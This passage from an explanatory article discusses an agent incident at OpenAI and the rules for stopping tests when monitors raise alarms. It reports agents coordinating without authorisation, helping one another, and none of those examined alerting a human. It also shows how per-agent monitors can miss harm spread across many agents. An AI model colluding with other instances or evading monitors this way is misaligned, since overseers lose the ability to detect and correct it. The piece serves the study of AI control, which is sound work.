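The time available to respond depends on how fast the problem grows. The main message board in July went from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, a group growing at the July board's early pace would quadruple. Growth from four agents to 16 is manageable, but growth from 200 to 800 is much less so. OpenAI is also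 working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

The rule requires staff to have a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June the employees on call needed a reason to stop it and didn't think they had one.

A company also has to decide which anomalies count as warning signs. The damage so far is a poor guide, because a note asking for a missing file harms nobody. OpenAI plans to match its response to the severity of the problem, which could repeat June's mistake if staff judged severity by damage alone. But its list of warning signs includes unauthorised coordination between agents, even if the agents have not yet done any harm. The number of agents involved, and how fast it is rising, would also be useful signs.

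A stopping rule doesn't help if the monitors miss the problem. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. If so, a week without alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Do defences against an attacker also cover accidents?

Much of this testing might seem unnecessary if a company already defends itself against a clever adversary in control of every instance. Mallen thinks safeguards that hold against the worst possible AI will also hold against milder kinds of misalignment. OpenAI's changes since July support this view. It has strengthened isolation and narrowed network access, which are ordinary protections against attackers and would probably have hindered its agents whatever their goals.

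This reasoning works best for defences that limit what anyone can do. It is weaker for defences that rely on recognising bad behaviour, because each action may look harmless. Suppose the company's storage fails at 200,000 requests a minute, and its monitor flags any agent that makes more than 100 requests a minute. If all 5,000 agents make 50 requests a minute, the total is 250,000 and the storage fails, but the monitor flags none of them. A thorough test against an adversary could reveal this, since an adversary might overload the storage on purpose. But testers have limited time and may concentrate on attacks that would benefit an adversary, such as data theft, and overlook a failure that benefits nobody.

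Such defences also do little about poor work. If an AI's safety research looks sound but is careless, there is no attack to block. Mallen also doubts that companies will manage to prove their systems safe against a worst-case adversary. Tests with milder assumptions could justify cheaper safeguards, such as having one instance monitor another, since a selfish instance gains little by protecting another. The July incident is a reason for caution about that idea, because OpenAI's agents often helped one another at some risk to their own tasks, and none of the agents whose records the investigators examined alerted a human.

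A defence can start a cascade or make one worse, as the Toyokawa bank's notice did. Stopping every agent at the first alarm makes sense if they may be conspiring, but a false alarm would leave 5,000 jobs unfinished, and the people and programs waiting for the results would have to react.
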